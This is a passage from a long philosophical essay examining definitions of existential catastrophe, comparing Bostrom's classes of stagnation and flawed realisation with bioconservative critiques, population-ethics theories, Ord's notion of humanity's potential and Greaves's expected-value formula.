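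This is a good answer to the claim that equal rights require equal natures. It is less reassuring about power, because tall people's advantage over short people is too small for them to easily take over the institutions that restrain them. Bostrom admits that someone might try to create a being capable of taking over the planet, and says its creator would have to ensure that it was humane. Fukuyama's point about linked traits is a reason for caution now, but it does not show that humanity should never be able to change itself, since our descendants might understand the links much better.

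The bioethicist Leon Kass raises a more basic objection in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003). He considers the usual worries about safety, fairness and coercion, but thinks the central question is whether using a technology is good, which we would still have to ask even if it were safe and available to everyone. Turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and he thinks that trying to turn a man into more than a man might be as well. He suggests that there may be something good in the limits of human life, including the cycle of growth and decline.

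Bostrom quotes the passage about the cockroach and objects that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and a tendency to commit murder and genocide, so we should not take what is natural as a guide to what is good. But Kass agrees with this in the paragraph before that passage, where he says that nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease, and that we cannot tell from being given something whether to keep it. He asks which parts of human nature are good enough to protect. Bostrom has a better reply to Kass's claim that mastering our own nature would inevitably leave us like the drugged citizens of *Brave New World*. He points out that the novel's rulers deliberately stunt their citizens' abilities, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose.

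The philosopher Michael Sandel is mainly concerned with the attitude behind enhancement. In *The Case against Perfection* (2004), he argues that parents who cannot choose their children's traits learn humility and an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May. He also argues that people who know their talents are partly luck have a reason to share with the less lucky. If everyone chose their talents, the successful would think they deserved everything they had. Sandel does not object to curing disease, which he says allows a child's natural capacities to flourish.

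Bostrom's replies to other bioconservatives do not answer Sandel's objection. Bostrom argues that a child whose parents chose her genes has as much freedom as one whose genes came from chance, and often more. But Sandel says explicitly that the child's autonomy is not the problem. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock comes closer when she says that opponents of genetic enhancement really object to a style of parenting, not to a technology. Overbearing parents can do plenty of damage without gene editing, through piano lessons for example, and a humble parent might use it sparingly.

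In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement and criticises four thinkers, including Bostrom. He argues that the value of an experience depends partly on the species of the person having it, so humans have strong reason to remain human. Finishing a marathon, for instance, would mean little to a being that could run as fast as a car. He also warns that radical life extension could remove very valuable experiences from our lives and that posthumans might become tyrants. Agar does not object to all enhancement, however. According to Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, he defended enhancements in an earlier book that would enrich children's life plans instead of constraining them.

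Bostrom's best reply is that we would already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. We live in cities, talk to people on the other side of the world and survive diseases that killed our ancestors, and we do not think this has made us less worthy of respect. Agar could answer that the hunter-gatherer would recognise most of what matters in our lives because we still share her basic desires and emotions, but that she might not recognise much in the life of a being who could switch grief off.

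Bostrom's definition allows bioconservatives to call some posthuman futures catastrophes. If our descendants became clever but loveless, for example, that could be a flawed realisation. But he also expects a mature civilisation to be able to modify human biology, so a world that could never do this would arguably be stagnant, however good its people thought their lives were. A transhumanist can therefore call a permanently human future a catastrophe just by applying the test for stagnation, while a bioconservative has to argue that a posthuman future is flawed.

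### Keeping our options open

Bostrom's other argument does not assume that we already know what is valuable. He thinks our present ideas about value may be confused, and that we may not even be able to imagine the best futures yet. We should therefore preserve and improve our ability to discover what is valuable and to act on it. In the same way, a traveller who has not decided where to go has a good reason to keep her passport valid. He says we should try to reach a state in which humanity:

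- is more intelligent, knows more and has better judgement;
- is much better at solving problems that require worldwide cooperation;
- has far greater technology and resources;
- has kept its values from being corrupted, and if possible has improved them.

Cooperation and technology would give humanity more options. Knowledge would help people foresee where each option would lead, and good values would make them more likely to choose well.

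A mature civilisation also need not use all its powers. If it debates the question for ten thousand years and decides that a quiet life on Earth is best, its members can live as people do in the contented society, without building space probes or altering their bodies. A society that has permanently lost the ability to go further cannot make the opposite choice. If we do not know which life is better, it seems safer to be able to choose either. Bostrom even thinks that humanity should ideally gain the means of "collective euthanasia", in the unlikely case that long and careful thought showed a quick end to be preferable.

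This is a better defence of technological maturity than the argument from capability to value, because it does not assume that more people make a better world or that posthumans would live better than we do. Someone who is 90% sure that the contented society is ideal might still want to keep the alternative open in case she is wrong.

But the argument does not support everything that Bostrom classifies as stagnation. In one version of the contented society, an early government destroyed the knowledge and materials needed for further progress, and nobody can ever recover them. In another, every generation discusses whether to develop more technology and freely votes against it. Only the first society has lost its options, since the second could have changed course at any time in its billion years. Yet both count as permanent stagnation, because neither ever reaches technological maturity.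 Bostrom might say that the second society was already mature if it could have developed the technology "easily and quickly", but developing it might have taken centuries of research.

More technology also brings dangerous options. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. One of them might be black, a discovery that lets almost anyone cause enormous destruction and against which there is no effective defence. Nuclear weapons could have been like this if they had not needed rare and expensive material. He thinks gaining some technologies before we are wise enough to handle them might doom us, and he admits that the worldwide surveillance needed to prevent this could itself lead to permanent tyranny. This is why his list includes judgement, cooperation and good values. The test for stagnation, however, depends only on technological capability, so a society can pass or fail regardless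 of how wise or peaceful it is.

Moral uncertainty alone is also not enough to show that we should aim for technological maturity. Bostrom imagines an event whose only significant effect is to reduce biodiversity, and supposes we are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. If we are sure that the event would not be good and think it might be bad, we have a reason to prevent it. This is convincing because we have nothing to lose by preventing it. But technological maturity might turn out terribly, in which case stagnation would have been better. We therefore have to estimate how likely the good and bad outcomes are.

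Even if a civilisation can leave its technology unused, its members may not be free to do so. Fukuyama asks, "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?" Kass considers what would happen if most children took drugs to improve their memory. Parents who refused might look neglectful, so the choice would become almost compulsory. Bostrom himself worries that a mature civilisation might split into competing factions. To protect a quiet way of life, a civilisation might have to stop some members from enhancing themselves, which would restrict the individual freedom that transhumanists defend.

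Kass also argues that we have not mastered nature if we control the means but do not know which goals are good. Without that knowledge, some impulse or desire determines what we do with our power, and that impulse is itself part of the nature we claim to have mastered. Bostrom could answer that he wants humanity to gain wisdom as well as power. But we would still need some way to tell whether our values had improved or become corrupted. If people with redesigned minds said they now understood value better, we would want to know what had guided the redesign.

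Some people value restraint for its own sake. Sandel praises the willingness "to rein in the impulse to control", and someone who shares this attitude is unlikely to accept near-maximum control over nature as a measure of success. Bostrom could reply that restraint requires power, since we don't admire a man for staying sober on an island without alcohol. A technologically mature civilisation that left the stars alone would then show more restraint than one that could not reach them. But a man who used to drink may also show restraint by refusing to keep whisky in the house, and the contented society could decline to develop certain powers for the same reason.

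### Should stagnation be treated separately from extinction?

Even people who share Bostrom's values have criticised the way he groups these outcomes. Arepo (2022) points out that "existential catastrophe" covers a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the Sun dies, in a post on a forum for effective altruists titled *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*. Arepo strongly favours theories on which additional good lives make the world better, but still calls this use of the term "needlessly biasing". He says it would make everyone's adoption of a different theory of population ethics an existential catastrophe.

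This is not quite true of Bostrom's 2013 definition. People who rejected totalism could still develop mature technology and then decide not to fill the galaxy. Their future would be a catastrophe only if we judged it dismally flawed. But Arepo is right that the term makes one answer to a moral question look like part of the subject.

Arepo proposes discussing how long civilisation lasts separately from how good life is while it lasts. He would therefore class some cases of stagnation as "premature extinction". If a disaster traps humanity on Earth, for example, he thinks most of the loss comes from its dying out much sooner than it could have. This term is clearer than "permanent stagnation", but it still treats the contented society's end after a billion years as premature.

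Cremer and Kemp would go further and study the risks of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and from the question of which forms of society are good. Researchers could then estimate how likely humanity is to remain on Earth without deciding whether that would be a failure.

Keeping the topics apart also has a practical benefit. Someone may want to prevent a deadly pandemic but see nothing wrong with the contented society. If she hears that both are existential catastrophes, she may start to doubt what researchers tell her about the pandemic.

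Bostrom's category of stagnation includes very different futures, however, so separating it from extinction would not be enough. One is a collapse that leaves the survivors hungry and unable to rebuild, which people with almost any values would want to prevent. Another is the contented society, which many people would be glad to live in. They belong to the same category only because neither reaches technological maturity.

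## Does the concept depend on total utilitarianism?

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

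If we count only deaths, most people are right. In a world of 8 billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and killing the survivors as well adds only 80 million. But Parfit also considered the future that extinction would prevent. Earth will probably stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the 80 million survivors rebuild, almost all of human history may still be to come.

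Parfit thought that some non-utilitarians would agree with him, including people who see little value in a larger sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. Human extinction would end all three. So his comparison does not show whether extinction is so bad because of the number of happy lives it prevents or for some other reason.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison and then quantifies it, starting with his cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. Reducing the risk of losing this future by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or 100 million.

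Bostrom also gives much larger estimates. If humans settle other planets, he thinks there could be at least 10³⁴ years of human life. If future minds run mainly on computers, he puts the minimum at 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² ordinary lives. He says that even if this last figure has only a 1% chance of being correct, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives, but his own figures give 10³⁰. Correcting the mistake strengthens his conclusion, though we may doubt such calculations if an error by a factor of ten billion leaves the conclusion unchanged. Bostrom says in a note that theories which add up value have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small probabilities.

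Ten years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that for every second we delay settling space, we lose the chance to create about 10²⁹ lives on computers in our supercluster of galaxies. This seems to support developing technology as fast as possible.

Bostrom instead concludes that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four". Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices today could probably delay space settlement only by years or decades. If a good future lasts a billion years, starting it 10 million years late loses 1% of it, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses the same share in expectation. Bostrom therefore says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

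People can accept this argument without being utilitarians about what makes a life good. They might value relationships, noble character or beauty as well as happiness. The argument still relies on his assumptions that value adds up across lives and does not depend on when those lives take place. He thinks weaker versions of these assumptions would be enough, as long as some significant part of what is good adds up in this way.

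All of this concerns how much priority we should give to existential risk. It does not show that we need totalism to decide which events are existential catastrophes. We can test whether we do by comparing two good futures of very different sizes.

### Two good futures

In the first future, a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. In the second, humanity settles space and people live 10³⁴ years in total. Suppose every life lasts 100 years and has a welfare of 10. The Earth future then contains 10¹⁶ lives and the space future contains 10³².

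Suppose also that the people in the Earth future are technologically mature and choose to stay at home. Unlike the contented society, they have not stagnated, so their future is an existential catastrophe only if it is dismally flawed. Whether it is dismally flawed depends on our axiology, as we saw with a smaller example.

The table compares the two futures with immediate extinction under several theories. The averagism figures rest on the assumption that about 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 5. The other figures leave out past lives, which are the same in all three outcomes. Only the person-affecting row includes what people now alive would lose.

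| Theory | What matters | Extinction now | Earth future | Space future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Totalism | Total welfare | 0 | 10¹⁷ | 10³³ |
| Averagism | Average welfare of everyone who ever lives | 5 | 9.99995 | Almost exactly 10 |
| Critical-level view, with the level at 4 | Each life's welfare minus 4 | 0 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10³² |
| Critical-level view, with the level at 12 | Each life's welfare minus 12 | 0 | −2 × 10¹⁶ | −2 × 10³² |
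| Person-affecting view | Whether an outcome is worse for someone | 8 billion people lose about 40 years each | No loss | No loss |
| Bounded view | n/(n + 10¹²), where n is the number of future lives | 0 | 0.9999 | Almost exactly 1 |

For a totalist, the Earth future has only one part in 10¹⁶ of the value of the space future. Humanity would lose nearly as much by staying on Earth as by dying out, even though people would live good lives for a billion years, so a totalist would class the Earth future as dismally flawed.

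An averagist disagrees, because adding more lives of the same quality barely changes the average. The Earth future falls short of the space future by 0.00005, while extinction falls short by 5, 100,000 times as much. But extinction comes out worse here only because we assumed future lives would be better than past ones. If they were worse, extinction would raise the average, so averagism is not a very reliable reason to oppose extinction either.

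On a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level. If the level is 4, the verdict is the same as on totalism. If it is 12, lives that are good for the people living them but fall below it make the world worse. The space future is then by far the worst of the three outcomes because it contains the most of these lives.

The person-affecting row assumes that nobody alive today will live long enough for the difference between the two futures to affect them. The Earth future is therefore not worse for anyone, but extinction is still terrible for the people it kills.

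On the bounded view, each extra life adds less value than the one before, and the total can never exceed 1. The first trillion lives provide half of the possible value. The Earth future is therefore only about one ten-thousandth less valuable than the space future, which makes it hard to call a catastrophe.

However, this depends on the number we put in the formula. If we replace 10¹² with 10²⁴, the value of the Earth future falls to about 0.00000001 while the space future stays close to 1. Someone who thinks value is bounded therefore also has to explain why the Earth future comes close to the bound.

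It also matters whether every part of value is bounded. Suppose we keep the original formula but add 10⁻²⁰ for every life, with no upper limit. The Earth future is then worth about 1, while the space future is worth about a trillion. This illustrates Bostrom's point that his argument needs only part of what is good to add up across lives. Giving the number of lives a small weight is not enough to avoid his conclusion, because a small weight multiplied by 10³² can still be enormous.

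Totalism is therefore enough to make the Earth future an existential catastrophe, but it is not the only theory that does so. Total utilitarianism adds to totalism a duty to bring about the best outcome. This duty does not affect the classification, so a totalist who rejects it would classify the two futures in the same way.

### Other reasons to prevent extinction

Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them painfully and too young. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the main difference from extinction seems to be that other people will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the flourishing lives that could follow. Others think we should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity.

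Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts these two answers. On the second, humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and the proper response is to try to keep it going. Similarly, we might want a rare species of whale to survive without wanting as many whales as the oceans can hold.

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, instead sees the future of humanity as a project that people share. It includes the search for a fairer society, the growth of knowledge, the arts, and our hopes for our children and grandchildren. Adams thinks we owe this project some loyalty. He cares about how human history continues, as well as how good people's lives are. He might therefore be disappointed by a future that satisfies a totalist, such as a galaxy full of happy computer minds with no connection to our history.

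Bostrom infers that Adams has a strong reason to prevent existential catastrophes, since they would end the project or drastically limit it. This clearly holds for extinction, but it is much less clear for the Earth future, whose people can pursue science, art and justice for a billion years. Adams calls the search for knowledge "potentially endless", so he might regret it if they never explored the stars, but that would be a far smaller loss than extinction.

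Bostrom gives several other reasons:

- **Preferences:** an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences. Most of us want our children and friends to live, but a preference for settling distant galaxies is presumably rarer.
- **Democracy:** Bostrom thinks it plausible that most people would support reducing existential risk after informed discussion. They might still disagree about whether staying on Earth was one of the outcomes to prevent.
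- **Inheritance:** we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors gave us. People in the Earth future do this for tens of millions of generations.
- **Religion:** God might be displeased if we destroyed his creation, though not obviously if we looked after one planet and left the others alone.
- **Killing:** if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too. Nobody in the Earth future kills anyone by declining to build a spaceship.

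The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks many of us would lose interest in much of what we do now. A cancer researcher, for example, might see no point in looking for a cure that will take fifty years to find. Scheffler concludes that much of the meaning in our own lives depends on people who will live after us.

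Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong our species are partial, meaning they come from the attachments and projects of particular people, in this case the last few generations. Both philosophers give the researcher a reason to want humanity to continue. But she could work just as happily in the Earth future, where there are plenty of patients to cure, as in a civilisation spread across a thousand galaxies.

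In *The Precipice*, Ord gives similar reasons alongside his appeal to the long future. He thinks we should prevent extinction because it would kill people now alive, and because we owe it to earlier generations to continue what they began. He also thinks a civilisation that gambles with its own survival shows bad character, like a teenager who risks the rest of her life for a thrill. These reasons don't make the Earth future a catastrophe, because its people live well, remember their ancestors and take care of themselves.

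Ord's other reason is that humans may be the only beings who can understand the universe or act for moral reasons. If so, our extinction might leave nobody to appreciate the universe. The Earth future avoids this, but people moved by Ord's point may also want humanity to bring life to empty planets. Of his reasons that don't depend on counting lives, this one best supports calling the Earth future a loss.

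A future in which humanity stays on Earth will eventually end because the Sun will make the planet too hot. People who value humanity for its own sake, or who want its projects to continue, have a reason to hope that some people leave before then. But a few settlements around other stars could be enough for them, because they need humanity to survive and don't need there to be 10³² lives.

### A Thomist argument

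In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) uses the ideas of Thomas Aquinas to argue that Christians should treat preventing extinction as very important. He limits his main argument to cases in which humans cause their own extinction and leave no other intelligent beings to replace them.

Aquinas thought that our natural inclinations, including the inclination to have and raise children, reveal God's plan for us. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If we caused our own extinction, Riedener argues, we would fail in this duty collectively and permanently. We would also fail in every other human purpose, since we cannot seek truth or build friendships if we don't exist.

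Riedener also appeals to humility. Aquinas considered pride the worst sin and understood it as wanting powers that belong only to God. If we died out because we lost control of a technology, we would have badly overestimated our mastery of it and made a decision about life and death on an enormous scale.

Riedener's remaining argument concerns the special value of human beings. For Aquinas, humans are the only physical creatures who can know God, and this makes them like God in a way other animals are not. Riedener compares a world full of flourishing people with a world containing only a lizard enjoying the sun. A standard utilitarian thinks the first is much better but sees only a difference of degree, whereas a Thomist thinks the second lacks a whole kind of value.

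Riedener argues that trusting God to keep humanity from dying out should not excuse carelessness about extinction, just as trusting God does not excuse careless driving. Christians believe that God watches over them, but they still check their brakes and stop at red lights.

Many readers will reject Aquinas's claims about God and nature, and Riedener doubts some of Aquinas's conclusions about sex and animals. But he thinks non-religious people can make similar arguments. They need only believe that humans have a purpose they ought to fulfil and limits they should respect, or that humanity has a special value.

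Riedener contrasts extinction with a good future in which 10 billion people are alive at any one time for a billion years. He bases these figures on estimates of how many people Earth can support and how long it will stay habitable, so he apparently has a future on Earth in mind. His future contains ten times as many lives as our Earth future, but the space future contains 10¹⁵ times as many as his, so a totalist would consider his almost worthless by comparison.

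He also leaves open whether turning ourselves into artificial intelligences would fulfil our purpose or show excessive pride. His argument therefore gives Christians a strong reason to prevent extinction, but not a strong reason to see the space future as humanity's goal. Some might even think the Earth future is better.

### The interests of people now alive

Defenders of person-affecting views have a reason to prevent extinction because it would kill everyone now alive. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that the world's roughly six billion people would lose an average of 40 years of life each. He considered this a disaster on about the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. If nothing else is at stake, he thought, reducing existential risk is very important but "not completely dominating".

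He then considered that some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from space settlement. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of years might be worth a great deal to them. But they will benefit only if the technology arrives before they die, so they have a reason to want it developed quickly as well as safely. A totalist, by contrast, should always choose safety when speed and safety conflict.

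In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops this reasoning for artificial intelligence that far exceeds human abilities, considering only the interests of existing people. He says that individual deaths stand out from this perspective, while existential risk becomes a central concern when we also consider everyone who might exist in the future.

His simplest model assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well and cures ageing, they could expect to live for about 1,400 more years, because their annual risk of death would stay as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching it increases their life expectancy as long as:

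(1 − risk of disaster) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

The figure only compares launching immediately with never launching, so it does not mean that we should accept a 97% risk. People could instead wait while researchers make the technology safer, and Bostrom's next model includes this option. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under his formula is after about eight months, when the risk is still above 18%. After that, existing people lose more by dying of other causes than they gain from greater safety.

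Waiting one more year would reduce the risk by nearly two percentage points. *Astronomical Waste* implies that this reduction would be worth a delay of more than 18 million years if the disaster would also destroy humanity's long-term future. So people who agree about all the probabilities, and that it would be terrible if everyone died, can give very different advice about how long to wait.

Bostrom's model also shows that stagnation can be harmful on a person-affecting view. If humanity never develops the medicine he describes, people now alive lose 1,360 of the 1,400 years they could have had. They would lose all 1,400 in an immediate extinction, so on these assumptions stagnation is about 97% as bad for them. But they lose those years because they lack the medicine, not because they never settle space. If the people in the Earth future developed it in time, their decision to stay at home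 would not deprive anyone now alive of anything.

All of this depends on optimistic assumptions about medicine and on the person-affecting view. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a more plausible view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI development, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

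### What counts, how bad it is and what priority it deserves

We do not need total utilitarianism to decide whether humanity has died out prematurely or stagnated permanently, because Bostrom's tests for both are descriptive. But the theory of value does affect what counts as flawed realisation. A totalist counts the Earth future as a catastrophe, while most people who oppose extinction for the other reasons above can call it a success.

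Accepting totalism also makes a difference if extinction is the benchmark. Greaves suggests that we could count any event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. If the survivors of Parfit's 99% war rebuild, someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of the deaths it involves will find the war 99% as bad as extinction and count it. A totalist who expects 10¹⁶ future lives will find it less than a millionth as bad and exclude it. The totalist will, however, count the Earth future, which her opponent excludes. Greaves assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, and says that people who disagree would need a different benchmark.

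How bad extinction is depends much more on our values. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence views" from "further-loss views". On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example because people suffer and die. On a further-loss view, it is also bad because of what it prevents. Torres adds a third group, who think extinction would be good or better than survival.

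Totalism is one further-loss view, but people who agree with Adams or Frick can also hold one. Greaves says that extinction could be enormously bad even if totalism is false. However, these other views do not specify how many lives the loss is worth. Frick gives a reason to preserve humanity for its own sake, but we cannot multiply that reason by 10⁻⁸ and compare the result with the benefits of a malaria programme. Bostrom's figures therefore depend on totalism or something like it, although one can believe that extinction would be a terrible loss without accepting such a view.

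Totalism also doesn't settle how much priority to give existential risk. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that advocates often exaggerate the value of reducing this risk. He says they look at the total risk over a very long time instead of the risk in a particular period, ignore the dangers that will remain in other periods, and overlook how populations change.

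Suppose a billion people live on Earth, and humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century. By Bostrom's simple calculation, removing this century's risk completely would save 10% of 10¹⁶ lives, or 10¹⁵. But humanity would still face a 10% risk in each later century and would probably not last anywhere near a billion years. Removing this century's risk would therefore add only about one century to its expected future, or a billion lives. That is still an excellent result, but it is a million times smaller than the first estimate. The larger figure makes sense only if humanity will be very safe once it gets through the present danger.

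Bostrom describes maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe as "at best" a rule of thumb, because we clearly have other moral aims. He recommends it mainly to people who want to help humanity as a whole and have limited time and money.

Riedener's Thomist, by contrast, can make preventing extinction a high priority without calculating how many lives are at stake. Riedener thinks that avoiding our own extinction is a strict duty not to do wrong, so we cannot make up for neglecting it by giving generously to the poor. But Thomist ethics also limits what we may do to prevent extinction. It forbids killing an innocent scientist to reduce the risk, even though utilitarianism might require it.

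## Does "loss of potential" or "loss of expected value" leave the values open?

Bostrom defines his classes of existential risk in terms of a goal, technological maturity, so people who do not share that goal have good reason to reject the classes. Later authors kept his idea that some disasters would be as bad as extinction even if people survived, but they tried not to say what a good future has to contain. In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Five years earlier, he and Owen Cotton-Barratt had defined it as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Neither definition mentions technology, posthumans or the number of happy lives.

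As with the definition Torres suggested, a transhumanist and a primitivist can therefore both accept the wording but disagree about which events are existential catastrophes.

### Ord's definition and the long reflection

Ord's definition does not mention extinction separately, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Greaves considers the definition essentially equivalent to Bostrom's one-sentence version, and notes that Ord also means the loss to be permanent. Ord uses "humanity" to mean us and any moral agents we give rise to, and he counts what we could do for animals and the environment as part of our potential. He leaves out Bostrom's list of classes and, with it, the reference to technological maturity.

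He also does not try to say which future would fulfil our potential. According to Cremer and Kemp, he takes that potential to be the entire set of possible futures and wants humanity to choose among them later. We would first reduce existential risk to a minimum, a condition he calls "existential security". Then we would undertake a "Long Reflection", a patient, collective discussion of what our potential is.

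The contented society has stagnated under Bostrom's classification even if every generation freely votes against new technology, but under Ord's definition it has lost nothing, provided that its decision is right.

Cremer and Kemp object that the plan is circular. They say we cannot tell whether we have reached existential security unless we know what counts as an existential risk, and we cannot know that until we have used the reflection to work out what our potential is. They also give the obvious reply, that an asteroid strike would rule out so many plausibly good futures that we don't need to know which is best before we try to stop it.

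The family has a harder problem if it can carry out only half the boxes. Cremer and Kemp think reducing existential risk will often be like this. People who think our potential lies in overcoming our biological limits see slower technological progress as a danger, while others see faster progress as the danger. They say Ord has already taken a position on one such question. He considers artificial intelligence the largest source of existential risk in the next hundred years, but by their account he recommends research on building advanced AI safely rather than delaying or stopping its development. People have to accept or reject that advice long before any reflection begins.

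The reflection also appeals to some people more than others. Someone who believes that God has already revealed humanity's purpose has little reason to put the question to a worldwide debate. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) describes a similar goal, which he calls "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks it would plausibly have very low existential risk, many flourishing moral viewpoints, many futures still open and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. He regards the long reflection as one version of it.

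These are values too, though they are much less specific than transhumanism. A liberal and a socialist could both want many moral viewpoints to flourish while they argue about the future, but a theocrat who wants one faith to prevail everywhere would see no advantage in that.

### From potential to expected value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine that a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which requires permanent destruction. If we say it is not, we leave out the kind of event we most want to prevent. If we say it is, and humanity later escapes, we will have called a temporary loss permanent.

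They conclude that potential "isn't binary". Their definition refers to expected value, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe as soon as it makes good futures much less likely, whatever happens later. If the chance of escape then disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe. They would call humanity's escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. They suggest that the origin of life was probably one.

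This changes how we classify missed opportunities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom compares humanity with the best it could achieve, so he counts a failure to achieve something wonderful as a catastrophe. They instead compare humanity's prospects before and after an event. Greaves says we might therefore call the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet a eucatastrophe, but not call it a catastrophe if nobody ever builds one, because then no event has occurred.

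The contented society does better on this approach. If its people were never likely to leave Earth, even a totalist can agree that they lose little expected value by staying. But suppose they were about to settle the galaxy when a vote ruled it out forever. A totalist will say the vote destroyed nearly all the expected value of the future, while someone who thinks life on Earth was already about as good as it could be will say it destroyed almost none.

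Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this kind of disagreement. By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one reader complained that they had moved the whole difficulty of the definition into the vague word "value". The reader suggested that, for Christians, irrefutable proof that their religion was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. One of the authors replied that value is "deliberately subjective". The author wrote that what counts depends on the moral framework, which seemed appropriate, but that the definition is not tied to any specific framework.

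### Greaves's formula

Greaves thinks "potential" should be understood as expected value, and she rejects two alternatives. If potential were the value of the best future that remains possible, a dictatorship with a tiny chance of escape would not reduce it. Even extinction might not reduce it, because there is a minuscule chance that a quantum fluctuation would recreate humanity. If potential were instead the value we could expect if humanity acted as well as possible, we would have to ignore some of the worst dangers. A permanent dictatorship, for example, is a catastrophe largely because we do not expect people to act well under it.

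Greaves also explains why we might define existential catastrophe by expected value rather than by the value that events actually bring about. If you help a stranger across the road, you change the timing of other people's lives, and so which children they have. One of those children's descendants might become a dictator who rules forever. If an existential catastrophe is any event that actually causes the loss of most of the future's value, then helping the stranger would be one. Greaves does not think this result is disastrous for a definition, since nobody could have predicted the outcome or should have acted differently, but she finds it a little strange.

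Her version of the expected-value definition says that an event C is an existential catastrophe if:

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

E(now) is the expected value of the world on our present evidence, and E(C) is its expected value if C happens. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction. So C must reduce expected value by more than a fraction α of the amount that X would. Greaves suggests 90% for α but says that 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks the choice is vague because the concept is vague.

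Comparing C with extinction has a technical advantage. The formula contains only differences in value, so we don't need to know how much value the universe contains in total or where zero lies. For instance, the happiness of distant aliens cancels out if they would be equally happy with or without us.

The phrase "if C happens" has two readings. In Greaves's example "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent. Only its inner circle knows that its rule is permanent, so everyone else continues to hope for a successful revolt. Years later, people discover the truth.

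We could ask how good we should expect the future to be once we learn that the discovery has happened. This is called conditioning. We should then expect a terrible future, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Or we could ask what the discovery would bring about, which Greaves calls counterfactual imaging. The discovery does not make the dictatorship permanent, so on this approach it does not count. Greaves prefers imaging because the catastrophe seems to be the takeover, and the discovery only evidence of it. She admits that conditioning would not obviously lead us to spend money on the wrong things.

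Expected value is calculated from the probabilities that the evaluator's evidence supports, so people with the same values can still disagree if they have different evidence. The timing of the evidence also matters. If everyone has known about a permanent dictatorship for years, they already expect it, so it causes no further fall in expected value. One solution Greaves suggests is to judge the takeover by the evidence people had before it happened.

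Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. They outnumber everyone we expect to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, and life eventually returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. She suggests excluding such a case because it does not resemble the dangers that worry researchers. Someone who thinks preventing torture matters most may see no reason to exclude it just because the torture ended.

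### A dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch

Adding some numbers to another of Greaves's examples shows how much the formula depends on the evaluator's values. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will probably last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. She gives no other figures, so suppose that, before the takeover, humanity had an 80% chance of a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of one worth 0, the same as painless extinction. The expected value was therefore 80.

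After the takeover there is a 1% chance of the future worth 100 and a 99% chance of life under the regime. If that life is worth 1, the expected value is:

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99

The loss is 78.01 out of 80, or about 97.5%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. The best possible future is still worth 100, so Greaves does not think "potential" can mean the best future still available.

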